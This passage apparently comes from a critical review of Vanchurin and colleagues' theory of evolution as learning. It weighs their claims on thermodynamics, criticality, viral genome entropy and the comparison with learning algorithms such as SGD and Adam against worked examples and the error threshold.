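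Several levels of selection require not only several timescales but also units that copy themselves and whose differences affect how many copies they make. Mountain ranges, for example, change far more slowly than the weather, but selection does not act on them because they do not reproduce. The theory includes copying as a separate principle, so the levels of selection come from both that principle and the timescales.

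### Conflict between levels

*Physical foundations of biological complexity*, an earlier paper by Wolf, Katsnelson and Koonin (2018), explains why new levels might appear. It starts from frustration, the physicists' term for demands that cannot all be met at once. Four equal spheres pack most tightly as a tetrahedron, but tetrahedra cannot fill space without gaps, so no arrangement is best both locally and globally. In some materials, conflicting forces produce a glass, which has a huge number of almost equally good states. A glass cannot pass through them all, so its present state depends on its history.

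Living things face similar conflicts. A cell that divides faster than its neighbours outcompetes them, but it may become a cancer that kills the body. Some bacterial genes protect their host against viruses but poison it if it loses them. The ancestors of mitochondria, which supply energy to complex cells, were once independent bacteria whose reproduction had to be brought under control. On this account, major transitions in evolution, such as the origin of cells and of multicellular organisms, each resolve a conflict by creating a new level of organisation and new controls on the level below.

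The examples are good evidence that conflict matters, but conflict does not always produce complexity. In the computer models that Wolf and colleagues cite, parasites destroy a well-mixed population of hosts and die out with it. Complexity evolves when the population is divided into compartments, so spatial structure is needed too.

The proposed route to criticality is more doubtful. Wolf and colleagues argue that conflict leads to frustration, then to a glass-like state, then to self-organised criticality, and then to evolutionary transitions. They note that a standard theory of magnetic glasses applies above six dimensions, and that a genome has far more because each gene or site counts as one. But the dimensions in that theory are those of the space in which the magnetic atoms sit. A three-dimensional glass of 1,000 atoms also has 1,000 variables, but it is still three-dimensional. The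 number of other genes with which each gene interacts would be more relevant, since in simulations such glasses showed self-organised criticality only when the number of neighbours grew without limit.

Wolf and colleagues also concede that self-organised criticality does not explain hierarchy, because critical patterns look alike at every scale, whereas cells and ecosystems look very different. They do not present a mathematical theory of how frustration drives evolution.

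### Temperature and the origin of life

The thermodynamic paper supplies some of the missing mathematics by maximising entropy while holding the average loss fixed, the same method Katsnelson and colleagues used to derive power-law weights. The probability of an environmental state, given the organism's trainable variables, is then proportional to e^(−H/T). Summing e^(−H/T) over all environmental states gives Z, a large-scale measure of fitness.

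In the simplest case, mutations are rare, each one quickly spreads or disappears, and no gene alters the effect of another. The long-run probability that the population has a given genotype is then proportional to Z^N, where N is the effective population size. If one genotype's Z is 1 per cent higher than another's, it is about 10 per cent more likely in a population of 10 and about 21,000 times as likely in a population of 1,000. Evolution is therefore more random in small populations, and earlier researchers had equated temperature, T, with 1/N. Vanchurin and colleagues keep T separate because stress and a changing environment also add randomness.

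They predict that if a population moves from temperature T₁ to T₂, the ratio log Z₁/log Z₂ equals T₂/T₁ for every genotype. The prediction holds only if the free energy, −T log Z, is the same at both temperatures, but free energy usually varies with temperature.

In *A Test of the Thermodynamics of Evolution* (2024), Sadasivan, Cantu and colleagues tested the prediction on simulated organisms that move in flocks, eat, reproduce and mutate. They used six starting sets of genes and varied the temperature by changing the area in which food appeared, with more than 100 runs for most combinations. The four temperature ratios lay between 0.90 and 1.13. For two of them, the differences between gene sets were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level (p = 0.014 and 0.021). The researchers attribute these differences to genetic change during the runs, and the deviations were larger where the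 genes had changed more.

The paper describes the results as consistent with the theory but "not conclusive", which is fair. Nobody measured temperature independently, so the ratio that tests the theory also defines the temperature. The simulations show only that moving the food changed log fitness by similar proportions for six sets of genes. All the changes were small, so this is a weak test.

Vanchurin and colleagues model the origin of life by comparing two descriptions of the same matter, as a collection of molecules and as a collection of organisms. Each description has a grand potential, a thermodynamic quantity that is lowest in the favoured state. Independent molecules have the lower potential at high temperatures and organisms have it at low temperatures, and life begins where the two potentials are equal. They intend the same scheme to cover later major transitions.

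The calculation does not show that such a transition occurred. It uses a formula for organisms that the paper offers only as an illustration, and it relates the biological quantities to the physical ones in a way that makes the two potentials equal. It also describes two phases that can coexist at the transition, as water and steam do at 100 degrees. Such coexistence marks a first-order transition, at which the system is not critical.

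### Variants of a virus

Romanenko and Vanchurin (2024) looked for phase transitions in real genomes in *Quasi-equilibrium states and phase transitions in biological evolution*. They took 1,500 to 2,000 genomes of the virus that causes Covid-19 from the United Kingdom for each month from March 2020 to December 2023. They estimated the entropy of the sequences and the average number of positions at which two genomes differ. These two quantities have a roughly linear relationship during what they call a quasi-equilibrium state, which usually lasts a few months, and the relationship changes abruptly in a phase transition.

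Entropy peaked when one variant replaced another. As Delta displaced Alpha in 2021, the entropy per variable site rose from 0.025 in April to 0.040 in May, then fell to 0.017 by July. Romanenko and Vanchurin interpret the fall as learning, which in their theory lowers entropy.

Ordinary selection would also produce this peak. At a position where two variants differ, the entropy is 0.20 when one of them makes up 5 per cent of the population, 0.69 when they are equally common, and zero once one has disappeared. The estimate may also exaggerate the peaks, because it extrapolates from short runs of neighbouring variable sites and so largely misses correlations between distant ones. If two variants differ at 50 sites, knowing which variant a genome belongs to fixes all 50, so mixing the variants adds at most 0.69 to the total entropy. Treating the sites as independent could add as much as 35.

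The data show that viral diversity changes in bursts, which might help to spot new variants early. But when one variant replaces another, the change is discontinuous, and this is not evidence of a critical point.

### Where evolution differs from training a network

Mutation is blind, whereas gradient descent calculates which change will lower the loss. The reply of Vanchurin and colleagues is that selection supplies the direction. Vanchurin (2025), in *Geometric Learning Dynamics*, derives this for small random mutations that survive more often if they lower the loss. The average change in a trait is

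−(β/4) × C × (slope of the loss),

where β is 1/T and C is the variance of the mutations. Suppose β = 1, the slope is 4, and mutations change the trait by +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. A mutation downhill survives about 60 per cent of the time and one uphill about 40 per cent. The average change is therefore about −0.01, as the formula predicts.

Blind variation can follow a gradient on average, but slowly. If a mutation of fixed size is equally likely to point in any of D directions, only 1/D of its variance lies along the gradient, so average progress falls as 1/D. Calculating the gradient avoids this slowdown, which is large in a network with millions of weights.

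A population partly makes up for it by testing many mutations at once, whereas ordinary training follows a single set of weights. Vanchurin and colleagues reply that in an infinite population, the distribution of organisms is mathematically the same as a probability distribution for one organism. They also count genetic algorithms as learning. Evolution is closer to these algorithms than to gradient descent, so the comparison with learning in general is stronger than the comparison with training a neural network.

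Fitness can also depend on the other organisms present. Let c be the share of cooperators in a population, and suppose that a cooperator leaves 1 + 2c offspring and a selfish organism leaves 2 + 2c. Selfish organisms always leave one more offspring than cooperators, so they take over. Average fitness is 2 + c, so it falls from 3 to 2 as selfish organisms replace cooperators. Selection therefore raises the loss if the loss is defined as minus the logarithm of average fitness.

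The theory can treat other organisms as part of the environment, and selection between groups can favour cooperation. But the loss then changes as the population learns, so a step that lowers the loss now may raise it later. The simple thermodynamic model avoids this problem by assuming that organisms do not interact.

Evolution sometimes has no loss to minimise. In the simplest replicator model of rock-paper-scissors competition, where each of three types beats one rival and loses to the other, the types' shares of the population repeatedly return to their starting values. Any function of the shares must then return to its starting value too, so it cannot be a loss that evolution steadily minimises. Frustration does not solve this problem, because a frustrated system still has a single loss, only with many minima.

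Vanchurin and colleagues assume as their first principle that a loss function exists, instead of deriving it. They defend this assumption as useful, in the way that differential equations are useful in physics. This is a legitimate way to begin a theory, but the theory's success depends on predictions that other theories of evolution do not make.

### Which learning algorithm evolution resembles

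Vanchurin's later papers address what kind of learning evolution performs. Learning algorithms differ in how they respond to noise in the gradient. Suppose the noise has 100 times more variance in one direction than in another. Plain SGD uses the same learning rate in both directions. Algorithms related to Adam use a learning rate about 10 times smaller in the noisier direction, and natural gradient descent uses one 100 times smaller. All three follow a rule that divides the learning rate by the noise variance to the power a, where a is 0 for SGD, ½ for algorithms related to Adam and 1 for natural gradient descent.

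Vanchurin places classical models of evolution at a = 0 and suggests that biological complexity arose when some variables began to learn with a = ½. This would require organisms to store information about past mutations, and Vanchurin identifies no mechanism for this. The proposed formula also gives a smooth change from one kind of learning to another, and Vanchurin acknowledges that a phase transition would have to be demonstrated in the limit of a very large system.

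The 2026 paper does not identify the algorithm. It starts from the Lande equation, a standard result in which the change in a population's average traits equals the covariance matrix of those traits multiplied by the slope of log fitness. This is already a form of gradient ascent, with larger steps in directions where the population varies more. Identifying the algorithm also requires the covariance of the noise, which, according to Vanchurin, nobody has measured. Measuring it would require records of genetic change over many generations and a way to separate selection from chance.

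### Whether criticality carries over

The claims in this body of work have very different support:

| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Selection follows Bayes' rule | Derived | Very large population, no mutation |
| Blind mutation and selection follow a gradient on average | Derived | Small mutations and a given loss |
| Evolution minimises a loss | Assumed | First principle of the theory |
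| Timescales separate because learning systems become critical | Assumed | Earlier work on neural networks |
| Life began where two potentials were equal | Assumed | Illustrative formulas |
| Most genetic variation lies in relatively few directions | Measured | Covariance of genomes |
| Diversity peaks when variants replace each other | Measured | Viral genomes |

Vanchurin and colleagues use criticality mainly to explain why variables separate into fast and slow ones. They say this happens because a learning system "is attracted towards a self-organized critical state". They base this claim on the 2021 derivation of power-law weights, which did not establish that the network was critical. If it was not, there is no criticality for the argument to extend to biology.

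Even a critical network would not explain the distinct levels of genes, organisms and populations. The theory requires wide gaps between the timescales of these levels, but timescales that follow a power law have no gaps. Vanchurin and colleagues expect phase transitions to create further gaps, but the transitions they describe in detail are abrupt.

The measured eigenvalues of the genetic covariance matrix fall roughly as a power of their rank, with an exponent typically between 1 and 2. About 100 directions account for most of the variation, although the genome has around a billion positions. But shared ancestry can also produce such a power law without a critical point, because it makes genomes vary together.

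Other work gives better reasons to connect evolution with criticality, but it does not rely on this theory. The Bak–Sneppen model organises itself to a critical point, and simulated gene networks moved towards a critical point under selection. Both results come from models, and fossil evidence has not confirmed the Bak–Sneppen model.

The mutation rate would be a natural control parameter for a test in living populations. Manfred Eigen showed that if the fittest sequence leaves w times as many copies as the others, it persists only if

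w(1 − u)^L > 1,

where L is its length and u is the chance of an error at each position. With w = 3 and L = 30,000, roughly the length of the Covid-19 virus's genome, u must be below about one error in 27,000 positions. Above that rate, the population loses the sequence. An experimenter could start populations of a fast-evolving virus on both sides of this threshold, let their mutation rates evolve, and see whether they converge on it. The experiment would also have to establish that the transition is continuous, and that fluctuations grow with population size as finite-size scaling predicts.
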